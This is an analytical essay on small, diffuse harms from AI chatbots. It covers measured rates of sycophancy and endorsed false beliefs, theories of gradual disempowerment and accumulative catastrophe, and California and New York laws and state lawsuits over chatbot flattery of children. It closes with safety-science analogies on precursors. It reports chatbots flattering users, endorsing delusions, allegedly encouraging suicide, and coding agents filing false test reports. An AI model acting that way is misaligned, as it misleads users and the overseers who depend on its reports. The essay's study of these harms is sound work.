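In all these trials, the researchers told the AI to persuade people. The trials are strong evidence that a company or government could use a chatbot this way, but much weaker evidence about subtle manipulation by a chatbot that nobody has told to manipulate. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of four divisive political issues in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes. Large-scale manipulation by ordinary assistants is therefore still conjecture.

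### One conversation in a thousand

Experiments can't show how often people get into trouble with chatbots in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such trouble in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had another Claude model rate the conversations for the risk that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it take over personal decisions.

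False beliefs were the most common severe danger, at 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed with users that there was a plot against them or that they were prophets. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe danger of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

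The researchers separately counted conversations with signs that the harm had actually occurred. In 0.048%, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some users had ended relationships or lost money as a result. In 0.018%, the user had gone against their own values by acting on what Claude said. Several had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates amount to 48,000 and 18,000 conversations daily.

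Sharma and colleagues think the true numbers are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. But the numbers could also be lower. The rating model matched human raters to within one level more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a conversation as severe when people would call it moderate. Many users also already had suspicions and asked Claude to confirm them, and we can't tell from a single transcript whether they would have acted on those suspicions anyway.

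For diffuse harm, the bigger gap is that the headline figures leave out conversations the researchers classed as mild, such as those with ordinary sycophancy or a failure to correct a small factual error. The figures therefore count rare serious cases without adding up the small ones.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe danger. Approval was also above average when users had clearly adopted a false belief, which suggests they hadn't noticed. It was well below average when they had acted against their own values, perhaps because many already regretted it. A company that relied on these ratings would learn about the actions users regretted but miss the false beliefs.

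### A million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, according to Sharma and colleagues, so the shares convert to the following numbers of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
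|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three numbers add up to almost 3 million, but some people show more than one sign, so the true total is between 1.2 million and 3 million. The total grows with the number of users. With 900 million users, the same percentages would mean another 70,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, even if the model had not changed.

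Some of these people don't have the condition. OpenAI compares its method to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400,000 of the 800 million users have psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the other users, it adds about 240,000 people. The total is 560,000, the same as in the table, but more than 40% of the people flagged aren't ill, and the detector has missed 80,000 who are.

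Even a perfect detector would only count people at risk. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and many people would bring them to any service with 800 million users. If ChatGPT made things worse for 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and better for 2%, it would harm 12,000 people a week and help 24,000. OpenAI would still have reported the same 0.15% if those percentages were reversed and ChatGPT harmed twice as many people as it helped.

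Estimating the harm requires knowing what ChatGPT said to these people and what would have happened to them otherwise. OpenAI has some information about what ChatGPT said. It estimated that an update to GPT‑5 had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But these figures measure how well replies matched OpenAI's own guidelines, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Emotional attachment is somewhat different because nobody could be attached to ChatGPT if it didn't exist, but an attached user may still be less lonely than before.

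(Lawsuits have blamed chatbots for particular deaths. They may show that a chatbot contributed to a death, but they cannot show how often this happens.)

### Effects too small for a trial to find

A harm could be too small for any of these trials to detect and still affect many people. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people a trial needs in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, roughly the size of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, while an effect of 0.02 requires 40,000.

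Such an effect would be trivial for most people, but it could change how many need treatment. Suppose that distress in a population follows a bell curve and that people more than two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3%, need treatment. If a chatbot raised everyone's distress by 0.02 standard deviations, that share would rise by about 0.11 percentage points, or some 880,000 more people among 800 million users. No trial has found such an effect, and a helpful chatbot could just as easily lower the number by about as much. The calculation shows only that a trial with a few hundred people per group cannot rule out either outcome.

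Slow harm is also hard to spot in the conversations themselves. OpenAI calls risks that become clear only over time a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs may be subtle and scattered among ordinary messages. Sharma and colleagues could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed someone who gradually stopped making decisions alone.

People may correct for flattery once they recognise it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly from whatever a chatbot tells them. Those who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic became convinced of false beliefs much less often than those who didn't. They quickly recognised an extremely sycophantic chatbot and stopped trusting it. But sycophancy still did them some harm, and real people reason less well.

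Real users also object to obvious flattery. They complained within days about the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 55% chose to continue with the moderately sycophantic one. If users reject only crude flattery, complaints and competition will remove it and leave the milder kind in place.

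### From small harms to catastrophe

Some researchers think small harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller harms of the kind usually called ethical or social risks build up until they pass critical thresholds. The paper contrasts this with the usual idea of a decisive catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes in one sudden event.

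*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the mechanism as a loss of resilience, in which each disruption weakens society a little until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. For example, years of fake videos and false reports might lead people to distrust every official announcement. An epidemic that a more trusting society would have contained might then get out of hand. On this view, a law that counts only the harm from a single incident, as California's does, would attribute the deaths to the epidemic and leave out most of their cause.

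*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, proposes a different mechanism, based on competition. Companies now need workers and governments need taxpayers, so both have a reason to care what people want. As AI becomes better and cheaper at more kinds of work, those who use it outcompete those who don't. People then lose their roles in the economy, culture and government, and with them their influence over how all three develop. This requires neither a sudden leap in AI's abilities nor a hostile AI.

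The argument also doesn't require AI to fail in small ways. An honest assistant could replace workers just as fast as a flattering one, so the argument gives little direct support to policing minor failures. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly approve whatever the AI proposes, important work may stop reflecting what anyone values.

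*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both theories for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose control. AI companies need reliable electricity, customers with incomes, and governments that let them build data centres. A society that is falling apart might provide none of these, so the damage could slow the technology that causes it. Supporters of the theories could reply that AI companies might sell mostly to one another by then, so the slowdown would come too late or not at all.

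Kasirzadeh's theory also lacks a measurable threshold. A chemist can measure the capacity of Black and Baldwin's river, but nobody knows how much distrust a society can absorb, or in what units to measure it. A regulator therefore cannot use the theory to judge how close the danger is, and almost any small harm could count as a step towards it. Societies also repair themselves, for instance by passing laws or by learning to ignore a source that misled them.

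The evidence covers only the beginning of either path. In experiments, flattering chatbots made people surer of themselves in a quarrel and a little less satisfied with their friends than other chatbots did, at least for a short time. In transcripts, a small share of users acted on false beliefs that a chatbot had endorsed. It is still conjecture that such effects last for years, spread through whole institutions and make a society less able to survive a shock.

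## What makes a regulator start policing a minor harm?

American legislators acted before researchers had settled how much harm chatbot flattery does. In September 2026 California enacted a law limiting how chatbots may flatter children, and New York followed in late October with a broader one. Two years earlier, no American state had a law on flattery by chatbots or on the attachments people form to them. Nobody had totaled the harm from either in the meantime, but several families had sued over deaths.

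### From lawsuits to laws

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters that users can befriend, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that acted as his romantic partner. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT brought up suicide twelve times as often as he did (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). These are the families' claims, not court findings.

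That same month, 44 state attorneys general warned twelve AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), internal documents showed that Meta had allowed its assistants to flirt with children as young as eight.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it could collect evidence about a harm before deciding how to rank it.

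Before December 2025, officials had worried mainly about sex and suicide. That month, a bipartisan group of attorneys general made flattery a concern in its own right by writing to the companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". In the letter, which was not binding, they demanded better safeguards and pointed to harm, particularly among vulnerable people, as the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) describes.

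California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and try to prevent sexual content. The law does not mention flattery. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in the same session, AB 1064, because he thought it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

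Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, simulating romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child. By default, children can chat for an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

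The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meeting a user's social needs, rather than by how a company markets it. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

A prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, without proving that the flattery harmed the child. If a company negligently let its chatbot flatter 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million. The penalty grows with the number of children affected, whereas California's frontier law, SB 53, considers only harm from a single incident. Families who sue must show actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so only the state can police harms smaller than these.

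### Twelve features New York forbids

New York's law, S9051B, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the State Senate's bill text, it covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. This includes ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The law exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer service bots and research or technical assistants, but only if they cannot discuss anything else.

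The law forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that does any of the following:

- (a) suggests that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
- (b) implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- (c) presents answers as its own opinions, or makes emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them;
- (d) engages in "flattery or sycophancy";
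- (e) raises the user's emotions without being asked;
- (f) uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- (g) deceives minors about being a machine without feelings;
- (h) simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general specifies by regulation;
- (i) promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
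- (j) encourages the user to keep secrets about the chatbot, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help;
- (k) puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety rules;
- (l) produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

A company may offer these features only after using an approved method to check that the user is not a minor. It can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult, though it may accept a user's claim to be a child. It must offer more than one method, including one that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information immediately after the check.

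The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. But the law does not define what counts as one violation. For a chatbot that flatters 10,000 teenagers ten times each, the maximum penalty would be $25,000 if a court treated the faulty feature as one violation, $250 million if it counted each teenager, and $2.5 billion if it counted each reply.

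### Eight states sue OpenAI

States can also act against flattery without a rule against it. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, and coaching people to kill themselves or hurt others.

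In its announcement, reprinted in KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), Nebraska also accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be "overly agreeable and feign human compassion". The state's main claim is that OpenAI misled the public by presenting ChatGPT as safe. If the courts accept this argument, flattery could help prove that a company deceived its customers, even though no consumer law forbids flattery itself. But a company could reduce its legal risk by warning people about flattery and changing nothing else.

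OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT to learn, find information, build skills or get things done, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

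An average can hide the users the states are worried about. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 12 minutes a day and one used it for five hours, the average would be just under 15 minutes. OpenAI's better defence is that all the allegations may concern events before the teen version existed. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

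Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability. If a court treats ChatGPT as a defective product, Florida may not need to rely on what OpenAI told customers about its safety.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, first tried talking to OpenAI. In September 2025 he was "encouraged" by its response to the Raine suit, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cybersecurity incidents, not chatbot conversations, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

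### Deaths, children or total harm?

Legislators and officials usually explained these measures by pointing to deaths. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, spoke of "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" when she signed S9051B. The bill's sponsor had earlier said that companion chatbots had led to "tragic outcomes". But neither state banned the flattery of adults in response to the sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025.

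Measurements of harm seem to have mattered less. Hochul's office cited a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, but those figures measure exposure rather than harm. The experiments on flattery recruited adults, so they give little direct evidence about the group both laws protect.

The order of events does not fit perfectly, however. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* points out that SB 243's sponsors introduced it in January 2025, three months before Adam Raine died. His death brought more attention to an existing bill, though Garcia's son had died before the bill was introduced. New York's sponsor also said that she had used current research, and much of her list, such as the ban on a chatbot's opinions, goes well beyond what the deaths alone would suggest.

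Officials also faced other pressures at the time. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to end a trial over teenagers' social media use and settle claims by nearly every state, which showed that consumer suits over children could succeed. Hochul signed New York's law a week before an election in which she was campaigning against big technology companies. Party rivalry explains less, since Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, while both governors who signed the laws were Democrats. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the deaths from that of the election or the Meta settlement.

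These laws list flattery alongside sexual content and encouraging suicide, and the lawsuits describe it as a way for a chatbot to win a vulnerable person's trust before doing something worse. Officials treated flattery more as a step towards a child's death than as a small harm that adds up across millions of users. It would probably be harder to get their attention for a minor harm with no such link, such as a coding agent's false report.

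Regulators have some reason to concentrate on children, who may be less able to discount a chatbot's praise and whom the law already protects from things it lets adults choose. A death also reaches the authorities even when thousands of smaller injuries go unreported, but a death is a poor guide to total harm.

### What remains open for adults

Once a company has confirmed that a New Yorker is an adult, S9051B no longer restricts any of the twelve features. An older state law still requires AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not human. California requires a company to tell adults that its companion chatbot is AI if they could mistake it for a person, and to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. The hypothetical assistant that overpraises its users' kitchen plans could meet all these duties and still flatter adults in both states.

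Adults can sue, but mostly over severe injuries, and someone who spent $40 too much on a kitchen has no realistic case. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports a 49-year-old woman's allegation that long conversations with ChatGPT caused her serious psychiatric illness. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports another woman's allegation that it fed her stalker's delusions.

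Rules meant for children may also give adults some protection. California lets a company skip age checks if it gives everyone the children's safeguards, and New York's restrictions apply to anyone whose age the company has not confirmed. Adults who refuse to prove their age should therefore get a less flattering chatbot.

### The case against policing flattery

Neither law defines flattery, and New York does not define sycophancy either. This leaves it unclear whether a chatbot that tells a girl her essay is "a great start" is flattering her or giving ordinary encouragement. Research tests do not settle the question, because even most human advice would fail the ELEPHANT test's standard on accepting the assumptions in a question. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold, which would not help a child who is about to give up on algebra. California's wording leaves room for deserved praise,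 and New York's attorney general can issue clearer rules, but until then companies have to guess what counts as flattery.

The laws may also violate the right to free speech. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, because the state could not restrict speech merely by calling it harmful to them. In 2025 the court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites, but states have long had the power to keep such material from minors and have no similar history of restricting compliments. Supporters of New York's law can argue that it regulates product design and not speech, but it defines most of the forbidden features by what the chatbot writes. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. A federal judge declined to say that it does when she let Garcia's case proceed in May 2025.

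A ban can also make a chatbot less useful, or even less safe. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that he is allergic to peanuts and asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday, New York's feature (f) bars the chatbot from using what he said on Monday, so it may suggest a recipe with peanut butter. The same rule could stop it from using a suicidal message from the week before. California avoids this problem by letting chatbots remember information needed for a child's safety. New York's ban on opinions would also stop a chatbot from telling a student which of two poems is better, and its ban on posing as a human character could stop the chatbot from playing Juliet while the student rehearses Romeo's lines.

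Protecting children this way requires checking adults' ages too. A 40-year-old New Yorker who wants a chatbot to remember her diabetes must first prove that she is an adult. California relies mainly on an age signal from the user's phone or computer. Without one, companies will probably be able to use facial analysis, identity documents or cryptographic proof of age, under rules the state proposed in May. Facial analysis sometimes gets ages wrong. If it classified 3% of adults as minors, 300,000 of every 10 million adults would get the child's version until they proved their age another way. Both laws limit what companies may do with the data, but people still have to trust the companies to comply.

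Finally, the rules differ by state. A Californian parent can turn on a chatbot's memory, but New York's law doesn't give parents that choice. California's law covers flattery only if it is excessive, while New York's has no such condition. A large company can write software for each state or apply the strictest rule everywhere, but a small one may find either expensive. OpenAI wants policies that apply to the whole industry. The problem is smaller for age checks. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy California's chatbot law and the one Colorado passed in 2026.

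These objections are strongest against New York's list, and not all of them apply to every way of policing flattery. For example, a company could measure how often its chatbot endorses false beliefs and reduce that rate for all users without checking anyone's age, but neither law requires this.

### Why not a duty of care?

Some legislators wanted a broader duty and less reliance on a list. An earlier version of SB 1119 would have made companies ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk of a covered harm" to a minor, according to a summary reproduced by CalMatters (2026). The final law omits this requirement.

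Such a duty of care would avoid several problems with lists. A company could let its chatbot remember a peanut allergy, because remembering it reduces the risk. The chatbot could also praise a good essay without the company having to check whether praise is forbidden. If a new design made children dependent on a chatbot in a way nobody had predicted, the duty would already cover it, whereas a legislature would have to amend a list. The company that builds a chatbot also knows more about its effects than a legislator does, so there is a good argument for making the company look for dangers and deal with them.

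But a duty of care works less well for small harms. SB 1119 covers psychological harm only if it is severe, so a duty based on that definition would not apply to flattery that leaves a million children slightly overconfident. Companies would also not know exactly what the duty required until courts had decided some cases, probably after serious injuries. A list lets a prosecutor act against flattery before anyone is badly hurt, but it also forbids some flattery that would have hurt nobody.

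California kept a narrower version of the duty alongside its list. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that allows child users must assess the risks to them and take reasonable steps to reduce any it finds. A company that tests badly may find no risks and so have nothing to reduce. Independent audits could expose the poor testing, but the first are not due until 2029 for chatbots already on the market, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. If a court accepts Florida's negligence claims, the result could be a broader duty that also covers adults.

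## When does a small failure warn of a large one?

Legislators in California and New York acted against AI flattery largely because they thought it could lead to a child's death. Investigators in workplace safety, aviation and nuclear power have long asked whether small failures generally come before grave ones, and they have decades of records to check. The results are mixed. Minor incidents predicted later deaths at American mines, but American airlines with more minor incidents were, if anything, slightly safer.

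### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known theory comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich wrote that minor injuries hold "the most valuable clues to accident causes". Many readers took the triangle as proof that reducing minor accidents would reduce severe ones in proportion.

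Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared all four editions of Heinrich's book. Nobody has found Heinrich's original records, and his description of them kept changing. In the first edition, the 330 accidents all had the same cause. In the second they were only similar, and in the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, mentioned a study of more than 5,000 cases. By Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of those would have injured nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents. Manuele doubts that the data ever existed.

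The ratio also makes no sense for some accidents. Manuele points out that a builder who steps backwards into a hole on the tenth floor does not have the ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt that the ratio implies. Heinrich also defined a "major injury" as any injury reported to an insurer, so a cut that needed stitches could count the same as a death.

Few people dispute the triangle's shape, and *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) reports that it also appears in European accident statistics. But unrelated accidents can form the same triangle. If a company has 300 near misses with a paper trimmer, 29 sprained ankles and one boiler explosion, its chart will match Heinrich's exactly, but making the trimmer safer won't prevent another boiler explosion.

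### Minor injuries fell faster than severe ones

Minor and severe accidents do not seem to have the same causes. If they did, preventing one kind should prevent the other about equally. In American insurance figures that Manuele cites, injury claims became 55% less frequent between 1991 and 2008, but the cheapest claims fell the most. Between 1999 and 2003, claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

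EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* gives a starker comparison. Recordable injuries in the United States fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. But this compares a rate with a count, and the workforce had grown. The insurance figures are more reliable, and they show that severe injuries also fell, but more slowly. Minor and severe accidents therefore probably share some causes, but not most.

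The Campbell Institute responded by redrawing the triangle around incidents that could have killed or maimed someone. A hammer that falls from a scaffold and lands beside a worker does no more damage than a stumble on the stairs, but it could easily have killed him. Manuele allows a similar exception for frequent high-energy accidents, such as those involving moving vehicles or live wires.

Researchers have also looked for warning signs in the severe cases themselves. ISHN's *EHS worldwide horizons preventing death on the job* describes a project in which 17 companies shared details of 72 deaths and near-deaths, 33 of which involved contractors. That may not be a warning sign, because if contractors did 45% of the dangerous work, about 33 cases would be expected. A study of only severe cases cannot show how common a supposed warning sign is when nothing goes wrong.

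### What 25,000 mines showed

The best evidence for Heinrich's claim comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, compared the incidents at each American mine in one year with deaths at the same mine in the next. According to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, their data covered 27,446 establishments from 2000 to 2012, most of them sand and gravel mines. Mines with more non-fatal incidents were more likely to have a death the following year. More severe incidents raised the probability of a death more than milder ones, although this pattern depended on how the researchers sorted incidents by severity.

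The warning disappeared when Yorio and Moore used intervals shorter than a year, because so many of the counts were zero.

Their result also does not show that preventing minor injuries saves lives, because minor injuries and deaths may only share a cause. A mine with careless managers may have more cut hands and more deaths, but better gloves would prevent only the cuts.

### Airlines with more incidents were no more dangerous

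Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang ran a similar test on the largest American airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured danger as a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. To calculate it, they added up the share of passengers killed on each flight and divided the total by the number of flights. For an airline with ten million flights, one crash that killed everyone on board and another that killed 20% would give a risk of 1.2 in ten million.

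They then compared this risk with each airline's rate of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and −1 would mean that one falls as the other rises.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
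| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four numbers are negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events had a lower risk of death. According to 1997 slides from the aviation research centre NEXTOR, leaving out the minor events made the measure worse, when it should have improved it. The pattern also held over time. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported accidents and incidents per flight doubled on American domestic routes, while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level.

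Fatal crashes were so rare that chance could explain the differences between airlines, so those differences don't show that incidents make flying safer. From 1987 to 1996, USAir had more than half of the total risk among the big domestic carriers, but Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% chance of such a lopsided result even if all the carriers were equally safe. If they were equally safe, there was no especially dangerous airline for incident counts to identify. Airlines with a good safety culture may also report more of their mistakes.

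Barnett and Wang still wanted safety staff to learn from every incident, but they objected to using the number of incidents to measure an airline's safety. The same objection would apply to ranking AI companies by how many minor failures they report.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close each small failure brought the plant to disaster, rather than assuming that all of them are equally informative.

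In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was not damaged. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators made much the same mistake for over two hours, and part of the core melted. In 1978 a review group had recommended analysing such precursors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, after the accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

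The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out a calculation for each of two kinds of event. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage (damage to the reactor's fuel) given that disruption. If equipment was only out of order, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

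In a simplified example with invented numbers, a plant loses outside power and has two emergency generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing. If both fail, operators have a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 50,000. But if one generator is already out of service for repairs, the probability is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000, and the same power cut becomes a significant precursor. Analysts therefore search a plant's other reports for equipment that was out of order at the same time.

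Something close to this happened in 1996, when an electrical fault during a storm cut off outside power to a reactor at the Catawba plant. A breaker then failed to close, so an emergency generator could not supply one of the essential circuits. Operators closed the breaker after almost two and a half hours. The reactor's fuel was undamaged, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

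The threshold is higher at some plants. In 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant triggered an automatic shutdown, and the estimated probability of core damage was 6 in a million. The NRC did not count the event as a precursor because the threshold for that plant is 18 in a million, the probability of core damage from a lasting loss of normal cooling.

Very few events qualify as precursors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 262 among the 63,005 events reviewed for 1969 to 2005, or 0.42%. In 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports, and a first screening ruled out 141. The NRC identified ten precursors, one of them through an inspection because the plant had filed no report. Of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, two accounted for about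 65% of the total estimated risk. A regulator who only counted precursors would have given those two the same weight as the rest.

The scores are only as accurate as the plant model used to calculate them. Analysts did not routinely include earthquakes until 2018 or high winds until 2020, so earlier scores for faulty equipment may have been too low. Nobody can check the probabilities directly, because no American power reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island. Scoring AI failures is harder still, because nobody has a list of the steps from a coding agent's false test report to sabotage like the one engineers can write for the steps from a power cut to melted fuel.

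### How Challenger's engineers got used to damage

Even a good warning is useless if people get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets.

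Rubber rings were supposed to seal these joints. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into one of the rings, which should never have happened under the original design. They investigated, calculated that a ring could survive much worse damage, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and came to see more and more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people followed the official procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives, and each decision seemed reasonable compared with the one before.

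The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in unusually cold weather. They could not prove that cold was the problem, and their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken off in both warm and cool weather. The link to cold became clear when the commission included the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F (19°C) or above.

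Vaughan's theory explains well how an organisation can see a warning for years without acting on it. It is harder to use for prediction, because NASA tolerated many other anomalies that never destroyed a shuttle, and a history of one disaster focuses on the one that did. But the pattern recurred in 2003, when insulating foam, which had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, fatally damaged Columbia. Engineers could get used to a coding agent's false reports in the same way.

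### Broken windows

"Broken windows" policing is based on a 1982 article in *The Atlantic*, in which James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued that visible disorder, such as an unrepaired window, signals that nobody is in charge and so invites more serious crime. There is some experimental support for the first step in this escalation, from disorder to petty theft. Kees Keizer and colleagues left an envelope containing a visible €5 note sticking out of a letterbox in the Dutch city of Groningen. The share of passers-by who stole the envelope was 13% when the letterbox was clean and 27% when the letterbox was covered in graffiti.

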